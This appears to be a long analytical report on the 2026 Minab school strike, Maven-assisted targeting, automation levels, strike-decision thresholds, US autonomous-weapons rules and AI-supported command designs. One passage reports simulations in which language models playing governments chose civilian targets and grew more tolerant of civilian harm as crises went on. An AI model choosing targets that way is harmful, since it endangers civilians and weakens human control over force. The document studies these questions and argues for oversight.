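On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while classes were in session. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

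Anyone can check some of the evidence. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump initially suggested Iran was responsible, and his government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

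The number of dead is less certain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), written for an anti-war website, says that in April the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

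By November the Iranian broadcaster Press TV was reporting 168 dead, 123 of them children, according to a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The figure 168 therefore appears both as the number of children killed and as the total death toll. Somebody probably confused the two early on, and the lower figures for children look more reliable because they come with a breakdown.

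In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who noted that every figure came from the regime. She also found it suspicious that locals spoke of 65 dead boys at a girls' school. If the prosecutor's later list of 73 boys and 47 girls is right, the school evidently taught both. No independent body has published a full count from inside Iran. Even the lowest of these totals includes well over a hundred children.

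### What unnamed officials say went wrong

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from anonymous sources. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relays a New York Times account of the preliminary inquiry. According to that account, CENTCOM drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The satellite images support this by showing how long the record had been wrong.

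In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed warnings that some records needed to be verified again. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, and the sources said this contributed directly to the attack on the school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) gives their explanation as "expediency". Analysts had been updating old records before the war but ran out of time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts began with mobile and higher-threat targets, so fixed sites like the one in Minab stayed largely unverified.

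Prioritising targets that might move was reasonable if fixed sites change slowly. But the school was a deliberate target, the kind that staff are supposed to vet well in advance, and its record had been wrong for about a decade. The focus on targets that might move left less time to check whether fixed ones had changed.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 21 September, reports that one analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them as early as 2019. The system that stored the analyst's remarks was not connected to the main targeting database.

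Bloomberg's sources, including officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation, describe an accumulation of small errors. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Hegseth had also cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine. It's unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

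CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts fit together less well than they seem to. If the platform warned commanders and they went ahead, they overruled it to save time, which is a failure to check rather than deference to a machine. If other staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The analyst's note resembles the triage trap because it never reached anyone who could act on it, though an unconnected database filtered it out rather than a ranking algorithm. All three failures could have happened to different people in one headquarters in the same week. The unnamed sources may also have reasons to blame commanders, software or budget cuts, and nobody outside the government can check their claims against the investigation's evidence.

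### Did AI play a part?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that people were at fault for the strike. His sources, mostly unnamed former officials and people familiar with the campaign, said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and failed to record publicly available information about the school. They also said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists. He argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

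Six months later, officials who said they had seen the internal investigation told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. Palantir, the Maven contractor, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the armed services panel, said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any involvement in the targeting, but that she needed to know this for a fact, according to the Iranian agency ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*.

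Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the software playing a part. There is no public evidence that software misclassified the school as a base. People had mislabelled it in the database years earlier. According to Bloomberg, staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If this is right, the software quickly passed on an old human mistake, and some officers treated the result as though somebody had checked it. Albergotti could be right about where the error began, and the investigators could also be right about why nobody caught it.

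### What the inquiries have found

In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM and promised to share the truth "when we have it". In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported, again from three sources, that leaders had not ordered a standard intelligence review needed to establish what happened. By September officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Both reports could be accurate if the military finished its investigation without that review, but its findings would then be less thorough.

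The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to keep the results private until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By late November there was still no news of a release.

The most important published finding comes from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, which on 17 September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report isn't binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than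 a criminal court would require. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

A day earlier, a congressional hearing was held on the wider problem. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. According to Oliverio, they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions shaped by AI. The Minab reports illustrate why. A human was in the loop throughout, but nobody who approved the strike seems to have known that the building was a school.

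### How one strike reaches strategic command

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day. Even if two of those strikes were disastrous mistakes, the success rate would be 99.8%, and commanders who judge their system by its average would be pleased with it. But that average doesn't reflect how much a single mistake can matter to governments, which were still dealing with this strike nine months later.

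Legitimacy is the most obvious loss. It depends on whether people at home and abroad believe a government is using force lawfully and with reasonable care. The UN mission's finding gives Iran's government, which has much to answer for itself, a strong case to make internationally. According to Sputnik, Iran has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, and is considering going to the International Criminal Court. No court has ruled, and the claims may fail, but American officials will have to keep responding to them.

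The silence may have made the damage worse. The Los Angeles Times reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told CENTCOM's commander in May that past mistakes of this kind had been "quickly acknowledged", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. In July Trump was still saying that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Although the military had cut target selection to minutes, the government could not, or would not, decide in nine months what to say about one of those targets. That delay was a failure of strategic command unrelated to the speed of the software.

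Allied trust is harder to assess. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspector general investigations into Minab and a separate incident in which AI-generated falsehoods reportedly led to an aborted operation. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they warned that such errors could weaken the public's and international partners' confidence in American intelligence. The article also notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

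The concern makes sense because an ally that strikes a target from an American list takes on part of the legal and moral responsibility for it. After Minab, its lawyers may want to see how old the record is. If each ally insists on its own check, the coalition loses some of the time the software saved. This is still a prediction, and there is no public sign so far that an ally has withheld intelligence or refused a target because of the school. In October, some foreign allies attended a CENTCOM symposium on preventing civilian harm.

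A government also loses political freedom of action, because dealing with the mistake takes time and support it could have used elsewhere. More than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth about the strike in March, and more than 70 wrote in October about civilian casualties. Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited the school in a resolution to impeach him. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. None of this stopped the campaign, which hit another 12,000 targets. By contrast, the Al Firdos bombing in 1991 did limit later strikes. Political leaders can evidently continue after a disaster of this kind if they are willing to accept the political damage, but the full damage from Minab may not be clear until they need votes or allies for something difficult.

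### Does AI erode commanders' intuition?

Some critics claim that officers who rely on AI will gradually lose the ability to judge a situation without it. This is plausible, because people learn to recognise a decoy or a nervous opponent by seeing many cases and finding out what happened. If software does the recognising for junior officers, they may become generals without having learned to do it themselves. Talbert warns that judgement will fade "exactly when it is most needed" unless institutions protect it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, fears that over-reliance could lead people to skip critical human review.

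These warnings come from people with relevant experience, but they aren't based on data about commanders. The West Point study can't measure a loss of skill, which happens over years, because it observed each cadet once, over a median of 12 minutes. Minab isn't evidence of lost skill either, because officers who fail to check a record in a hurry may be capable of checking it when they have a day. The analyst in Talbert's hotel exercise shows that human pattern recognition is valuable, but doesn't show that it's disappearing.

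The Pentagon makes the opposite claim with no better evidence. Its AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that engineers had built Maven's tools to "amplify human judgment". He said that Epic Fury was validating this approach, citing a fourfold increase in users, an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption and faster synchronisation of targeting. Those figures measure use and speed, and would be the same whether officers' judgement was improving or getting worse.

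The Army could test whether the software erodes officers' intuition by giving them the same tactical problems every year with it switched off, and comparing those who use it daily with those who don't. The test would be fairly simple but slow. Until somebody runs it, erosion is a reasonable but untested worry. Some intuition also isn't worth preserving, because it consists of bad habits.

### Errors without AI

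Defenders of AI point out that commanders made terrible mistakes long before they had it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Their error was the opposite of that of the Patriot crews, who trusted their system too much. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. A fair comparison must therefore be between officers with AI and officers without it, who are also tired, frightened and short of time.

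Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can kill people in horrifying ways and still be safer than human drivers. He also sees that the comparison is weak because automation lets a force strike more targets, whereas a self-driving car doesn't make its owner take many more journeys. If software halves the rate of mistakes while the number of strikes triples, mistakes rise by half. Some of the extra strikes would have happened later anyway, so the increase over a whole war might be smaller.

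The reply is strongest when the software does the checking. The record for Minab was wrong because people had neglected it, and a program that compared every old record with recent images might well have detected the fence. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-review the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. These checks could prevent another strike like Minab, and they may be the best use of the time that automation saves. But some officers wrongly believed in February that Maven would warn them if a record was out of date, and the new checks give officers a better reason to believe it. The more often Maven warns them, the less likely they are to check the records it hasn't flagged.

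## Which decisions should people make, and which machines?

A strike involves dozens of decisions, and a machine could make almost any of them, so keeping a human in control can mean many things. Engineers were working on how to divide decisions between people and machines decades before Maven, and they produced a scale for describing the division.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale of automation in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan used a revised version in a 2000 paper with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The scale runs roughly as follows.

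| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
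| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person |

A human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. "In the loop" therefore covers both an officer who compares a dozen options and one who can only approve or reject a single suggestion. Talbert's triage trap, in which software removes the alternatives before the commander sees them, begins at level 4.

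A single level of automation can't describe a whole weapon system, since designers can automate some of its functions more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They advised designers to consider first how automation would affect users' workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Where those consequences are serious, they were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than the choice of action.

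The next table applies their model to the kill chain in two cases: a missile launcher on a road and a missile already flying towards a ship. The levels are illustrative and don't come from any doctrine.

| Step | Function | Launcher on a road | Missile in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Gathering information | Software searches drone footage | Software searches the radar picture |
| Fix | Analysing information | Software proposes an identity; a person confirms it with another sensor | Software classifies the missile |
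| Track | Gathering information | Software follows the vehicle and gives an alert if it loses it | Software follows the missile |
| Target | Choosing an action | Level 3: a few options, including waiting | Level 6 or 7, within limits set in advance |
| Engage | Carrying out the action | Level 5: software sends the order once a person approves | Level 6 or 7, within the same limits |
| Assess | Gathering and analysing information | Software compares images; people judge whether the strike served its purpose | Software reports whether the missile is still flying |

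*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes tools that help commanders observe and orient from tools that suggest what to do, and puts Maven in the second group. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a busy officer may open only the images the software ranks highest.

### When to act

The two columns differ mainly because the mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose a sensor reports a threat that is real with probability *p*. If the force holds fire against a real threat, the miss does harm *M*. If it fires and the threat isn't real, the wrongful strike does harm *F*. Correct decisions are assumed to do no harm.

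Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Striking is better when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

This is the earlier rule for the launcher, with the cost of missing it in place of the benefit of destroying it.

In missile defence, failing to fire at a real threat may sink the ship, while a wrongful shot usually wastes an interceptor. If the harm from a miss (*M*) is 100 and the harm from a wrongful shot (*F*) is 10, the crew should fire whenever the probability that the threat is real (*p*) is above 10/110, or about 9%. In a crisis between two countries that aren't at war, a wrongful strike might start one. If *M* is still 100 but *F* is 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. A 60% probability would therefore justify firing in the first case and holding fire in the second.

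(Air defence doesn't always belong in the first case. When a Patriot crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, *F* is far more than the price of an interceptor.)

### When to wait

The threshold only compares striking with not striking, but often the officer can also spend ten minutes checking first. Suppose the launcher is in the crisis case, *p* is 95%, and a check would catch half of the errors. Striking now has an expected loss of 5% × 1,000 = 50. The check would reduce that by 25, so it is worth making if the expected loss from the delay is less than 25.

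| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Hold fire | 95 |
| Strike now | 50 |
| Check first, if the delay costs 10 | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| Check first, if the delay costs 40 | 25 + 40 = 65 |

At 95%, the launcher is above the 91% threshold, so an officer who looked only at the threshold would strike at once. Striking at once would be right if the harm from delay were 40 but wrong if it were 10. In general, if a check catches a fraction *r* of the errors and the delay does harm *D*, an officer who would otherwise strike should check first when *r* × (1 − *p*) × *F* > *D*.

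Checks can also be wrong. If this one wrongly rejected one real launcher in ten, the expected loss from checking would rise by 9.5. With the shorter delay, it would then be 44.5, still slightly lower than the expected loss from striking now.

A weak check can be worthless even when checking itself causes no loss. Suppose *p* is only 80%, so that the expected loss is 80 from holding fire and 200 from striking. If the officer checks, catches half of the errors and strikes whatever passes, the expected loss is 100, so he would do better to hold fire without checking. A check that caught three-quarters of the errors would reduce the expected loss to 50 and be well worth doing.

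In the case of the missile approaching the ship, a check that caught half of the errors at 95% confidence would save 0.25, but stopping to check might lose the ship.

### What the numbers leave out

The calculation treats *p* as known, but an officer has only a confidence score. If software gives a score of 95% to vehicles that are launchers only 80% of the time, the officer in the crisis will strike at an expected loss of 200, when the expected loss from holding fire was 80. The same error would not change the decision in missile defence, because 80% and 95% are both far above the 9% threshold. Reliable scores therefore matter most where the threshold is high.

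Software's success rate is hardest to verify in a crisis. If software has been right in 95 of its last 100 identifications, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so that record doesn't establish whether it exceeds a 91% threshold. Crises are too rare to supply many comparable cases, and an opponent can make past cases misleading. Talbert describes open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from the real guns, and the deceived side lost roughly half its force.

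*F* is even less certain. Nobody can say whether a wrongful strike in a crisis is ten times as bad as a miss, and officials who try will disagree. If *M* is 100, the threshold is 67% when *F* is 200 and 99% when *F* is 10,000. A targeting system that displayed a threshold of "91%" would conceal that the figure depended on someone's guess about *F*.

Leaders usually have more than two options. For example, they might move the convoy that the launcher threatens. If that cut the harm of a miss from 100 to 20, the threshold for striking would rise from 91% to 98%. Diplomats and ship captains can therefore change whether a strike is the right choice without learning anything new about the launcher.

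The law of war also limits which trade-offs a commander can make. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, even if they think a mistake would have little consequence for them. The calculation is still useful for showing what two people disagree about. Both may think the launcher is probably a decoy, but one may think that missing a real launcher would be a catastrophe.

### Thresholds set in advance

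White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, thinks armed forces are already replacing Boyd's loop with something like this calculation. He describes three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, the software anticipates what the enemy will do. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", it makes a prediction, gives it a confidence score and acts automatically once the score passes a threshold. A commander sets the conditions in advance, so nobody decides at the moment of action.

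White wants commanders to choose those thresholds themselves, requiring near-certainty in a murky crisis short of war and accepting less in fast defensive fighting. The calculation supports setting a higher threshold in the crisis, but near-certainty is a demanding standard. With *M* at 100, a threshold of 99% makes sense only if the harm from a wrongful strike is set at 9,900.

But White's examples cover two different kinds of prediction. The Phalanx gun on a warship calculates where an incoming missile will be in a second or two, which is mostly physics, and it doesn't matter why anyone fired it. A system that acts before an opponent does has to predict a human decision. A crew that raises a missile may be training, sending a signal or preparing to fire, and the vehicle looks much the same in each case. White acknowledges that predict-act systems forecast what will happen without necessarily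 understanding why. That limitation is a serious weakness when a system has to predict an opponent's decisions in a crisis.

He also compares recognition software to the psychologist Gary Klein's account of experts, who match a situation to a familiar pattern instead of comparing options. One reader of his article objected that Klein's experts also notice when something they expected is missing, imagine how a plan might fail, and build a story about the causes of what they see. A program that labels the truck correctly has done only the first part of an expert's job.

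A threshold by itself also leaves out the value of waiting. A system that fires as soon as its score reaches 91% will fire even if another drone is about to arrive and resolve the remaining doubt. Commanders would need to add a rule for when the machine must look again, based on how long the target will stay in place.

Pre-authorisation also needs a way to end early. Besides limiting target, area and time, its terms might end it as soon as ceasefire talks begin, and they should name the person who can change them. Someone still has to remember to send the cancellation, and the weapon has to receive it despite any enemy jamming. If the link is unreliable, a short time limit is safer than relying on a recall.

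White proposes other safeguards besides thresholds. When a system is uncertain, it should default to a defensive or standby posture. Special teams should try to fool their own side's AI before the enemy does, and staffs should face random audits in which they reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand. The audits could be especially useful because they would show how many errors a human check catches, which people need to know to judge whether the check is worth its delay. White also worries that two automated forces could trigger each other before any leader noticed, a danger that no single commander's threshold can remove.

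### Friction in chosen places

Talbert would deliberately slow down only those decisions where a mistake is irreversible, which he calls friction, and let the rest of the kill chain run at machine speed. He would relax this friction in missile defence or against a swarm of drones.

Talbert proposes safeguards at different points in the decision to strike. Where there are enough people, the person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. Reviewers should commit to a judgement before they see the software's confidence score. The person approving a strike should first explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and should pause if they can't. Talbert also points out that people will mostly approve targets if it takes five clicks to question one and only one click to approve it.

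None of these would help with options that the software has already filtered out. For that, Talbert wants doctrine to require some systems to show competing explanations, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. On Sheridan's scale, he is asking for level 3 instead of level 4 when the stakes are high.

The value-of-waiting rule mostly supports his view. Friction is worth most when *F* is large and *D* is small, as with a building that has been on a target list for years. The rule can also show when a second reviewer is worth having. In the crisis example, one reviewer who catches half of the errors saves 25. A second who independently catches half of the remaining errors saves another 12.5. If both look at the same screen and miss the same things, the second saves nothing.

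Talbert's approach hides the confidence score from the reviewer, while White's lets the score trigger the weapon. Commanders can use both if they keep White's for intercepting missiles and Talbert's for strikes on people and places. The two would conflict if a headquarters trained its staff to distrust the score and then automated strikes at 95% confidence.

Talbert admits that his safeguards take manpower and time, and that people under pressure will find ways to avoid them. The one-sentence rationale looks the easiest to get around, because after a week of strikes staff will have a sentence they can paste in. He has no trial showing how many errors any of the safeguards would catch, though testing them in exercises with planted mistakes would be fairly easy.

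### The case against putting people in fast systems

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, think that adding humans to a machine-speed system will often make it worse. They argue that even if people have better judgement, the combination can fail because the system gives them no chance to use it. They are responding to the usual argument for combining people and machines, which is that the two are good at different things and so must together outperform either alone.

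They illustrate this with an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. When they can't keep up, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and speeds up the belt.

Simple arithmetic supports the worry. If 60 targets arrive each hour and a team can properly review 50, 120 will be waiting after 12 hours, and the newest will wait nearly two and a half hours. By then many mobile targets will have moved. If software finds targets faster but review stays at the same speed, the queue will grow faster.

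Hill and Gerras expect officers in this position to improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what is in them, or accept whatever the machine suggests. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for example by cutting the information it shows them or letting it handle more decisions automatically. Each of these clears the backlog, and officially there is still a human in the loop, but each can cause trouble elsewhere in a tightly connected system.

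A force that has only a few seconds per decision would do better to adopt level 6 openly, with carefully considered limits, than to claim level 5 while its operators approve whatever the machine suggests. Bundling decisions is also easier to defend when ministers read and approve a set of actions in advance than when a tired captain approves 30 targets to clear a screen.

Hill and Gerras's argument depends on people having no control over how quickly they must decide. A crew under missile attack has no such control, but an attacker choosing when to bomb a fixed site can approve targets more slowly. The American planners who put the school in Minab on a first-day target list weren't responding to an imminent threat from it. For most deliberate strikes, the argument supports approving fewer targets rather than removing the people who approve them.

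Claims about tempo can also understate how much time people have to review targets. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the human in the loop a bottleneck and says people had less than 48 seconds to review each target in the first hours of Epic Fury. But that figure is the average time between strikes, and each review can take longer because several teams can work at once and start months before the war. The essay also describes decision loops of under 90 seconds, but acknowledges in a note that the Pentagon has not confirmed the number.

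Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using AI advice. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, militaries could remedy this by removing the algorithm's recommendation instead of the officer.

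Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted as governments. All three models chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so choosing a model partly meant choosing how much harm to risk. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. These were off-the-shelf models that are now well out of date, and Drinkall doesn't claim that they predict how a specialised military system would behave. The reported results also don't include human players in the same crises, who might have done worse. Still, the simulations give no humanitarian reason to let machines choose targets.

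### What American rules require

The central text of American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It does not require a human in the loop, though the policy is often summarised that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop".

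The department hasn't said how much judgement is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The threshold calculation partly supports that position, since 9% and 91% can both be right. The vagueness also means that two commanders can comply with the policy while doing very different things. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, said that a human is always "responsible for the use of force", which can be true even if nobody approves the individual strike.

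The department requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are among the three both times. Developers must also test the weapon realistically against opponents who adapt, and give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

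Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they select objects and not people as targets. The exemption for defensive weapons broadly fits the calculation, because it covers cases where waiting is dangerous and a wrongful shot usually does little harm.

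The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask an operator for more input. This rule would improve many pre-authorisations, but an example in Just Security shows how difficult it is to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It's unclear whether the operator's selection of the formation covers hunting for each tank separately.

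These rules mostly don't cover decision support. The Department of Defense excludes systems that aren't weapons, which seems to leave out software like Maven when it ranks targets for a human to approve. A cruise missile that flies to a building chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous at most, even if the operator chose it from a machine's list. The strike on the school would therefore not have triggered the senior review. According to Just Security, it is also unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit.

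The Pentagon's tenets of responsible AI cover more of this software but are only weakly binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of them, told KJZZ that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction. Six of the ten officials in her survey had identified risks in using their projects in real operations.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring dates the order to 5 June and thinks it could lead to a major change in policy. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it isn't clear from public reporting whether the department has issued the update. Trump wants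 AI systems to be controllable, by which he means that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A weapon at level 7 could meet that definition, since its operator learns of an attack afterwards and can correct the next one. The public text sets no minimum for human judgement before a strike.

Congress has so far asked mainly for information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any waiver of the directive, including the reason, the weapon or technology involved and the expected duration. The duty also applies to any successor to the directive. But if the department loosened the directive itself, it would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices.

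Several members of Congress want firmer rules. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Another Senate bill, S.4682, would place duties on the secretary under the heading "Requirement for human judgment in autonomous weapon systems". It defines the use of force as kinetic force, which would exclude cyberattacks. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence authorisation act included an update of policy on "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems", which might cover decision support as well as weapons. Putting even the directive's present standard into statute would matter, because the department can rewrite a directive by itself.

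In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group ARI, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a more specific rule, a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay, and it wouldn't apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Her main evidence is research showing that drivers taking back control from automated cars can barely understand the situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. She bases the upper limit on research in which soldiers were worse at telling friend from enemy when their position data was ten seconds old. Because that research tested the effect of old data, it is weak evidence about the harm of taking ten seconds to think.

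A driver can see the road, but an officer approving a strike may need to find an image, ask who last checked the record or telephone a lawyer. Viteznik proposes a minimum of five seconds and would let commanders require more. ARI accepts that in 2003 a Patriot operator had a little under ten seconds before the battery destroyed a British Tornado, and that a five-second rule would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. When the target is a fixed building, a day's delay may do almost no harm, and five seconds is far too short to find out that the record is ten years old.

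## Which command structures have been proposed?

A five-second pause or a confidence threshold applies to one strike at a time. A force at war makes thousands of strike decisions and has to organise the people who make them. Most proposals for doing this with AI resemble one of five designs, although real headquarters mix them.

| Design | Who decides | What information moves | What limits its speed | If communications fail | How strategic command keeps control |
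|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised command through a shared picture | A senior commander | All data up, detailed orders down | The senior commander's attention | Units wait, or act without orders | It directs operations from one place |
| Mission command supported by AI | Subordinates, within their superior's intent | Dense data up, short guidance and selected alerts down | The subordinates' judgement | Subordinates carry on under the last intent they received | It sets aims and limits beforehand |
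| Mosaic | Commanders set tasks and choose plans; software assembles the forces | Tasks down, offers from units and plans up | The time commanders take to review plans | The force splits into cells that can still talk | It passes tasks and limits to many junior commanders |
| Headquarters staffed partly by AI agents | The commander, choosing from the agents' options | Raw data to the agents, options to the commander | Human checking | The remaining staff plan by hand | As today, but through fewer people |
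| Two-speed command | Software in defence; senior people for strikes of strategic consequence | Alerts from defence, full case files for the slow strikes | Machine speed in defence, human review elsewhere | Defence continues within limits, and the slow strikes wait | It approves every strike on a list of sensitive kinds |

### Centralised command through a shared picture

In network-centric warfare, a term military writers have used since the 1990s, every sensor feeds the same live map, so a general can follow and direct a whole campaign from one room. Simonetti and Tripodi, in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, place it in a long trend in which commanders moved away from the battlefield and command became more automated.

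The design suits strategic command in some ways, because a minister who wants to stop the strikes has to reach only one headquarters, and the officers there can see how a strike in one place affects operations elsewhere. But it depends on one commander's attention and on communication links to the forces. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) expect enemy jamming to keep commanders from seeing or reaching all their forces at once. They think the Pentagon's communications programmes have failed partly because officials decided who should command whom, then tried to build a network to match. Such a network may be unaffordable or impossible to build.

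A shared view of the battlefield can help junior officers act alone. A captain who can see where neighbouring units are doesn't have to ask headquarters before firing. But a general can also watch the captain's drone feed and call with orders. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, warns that an "omniscient operational picture" may tempt senior leaders to micromanage. It quotes the French Army's observation that some centralising digital tools "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative".

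In the earlier example, launchers stay in the open for between 10 and 30 minutes, and a crew that needs 20 minutes catches half of them. If a general telephones with a question that takes four minutes to answer, the crew needs 24 minutes and catches only 30%. The question might still be worth asking, for example if the launcher is next to a hospital. But the general will be tempted to ask about whatever is on the screen, and while he does so, he isn't thinking about whether the campaign is working.

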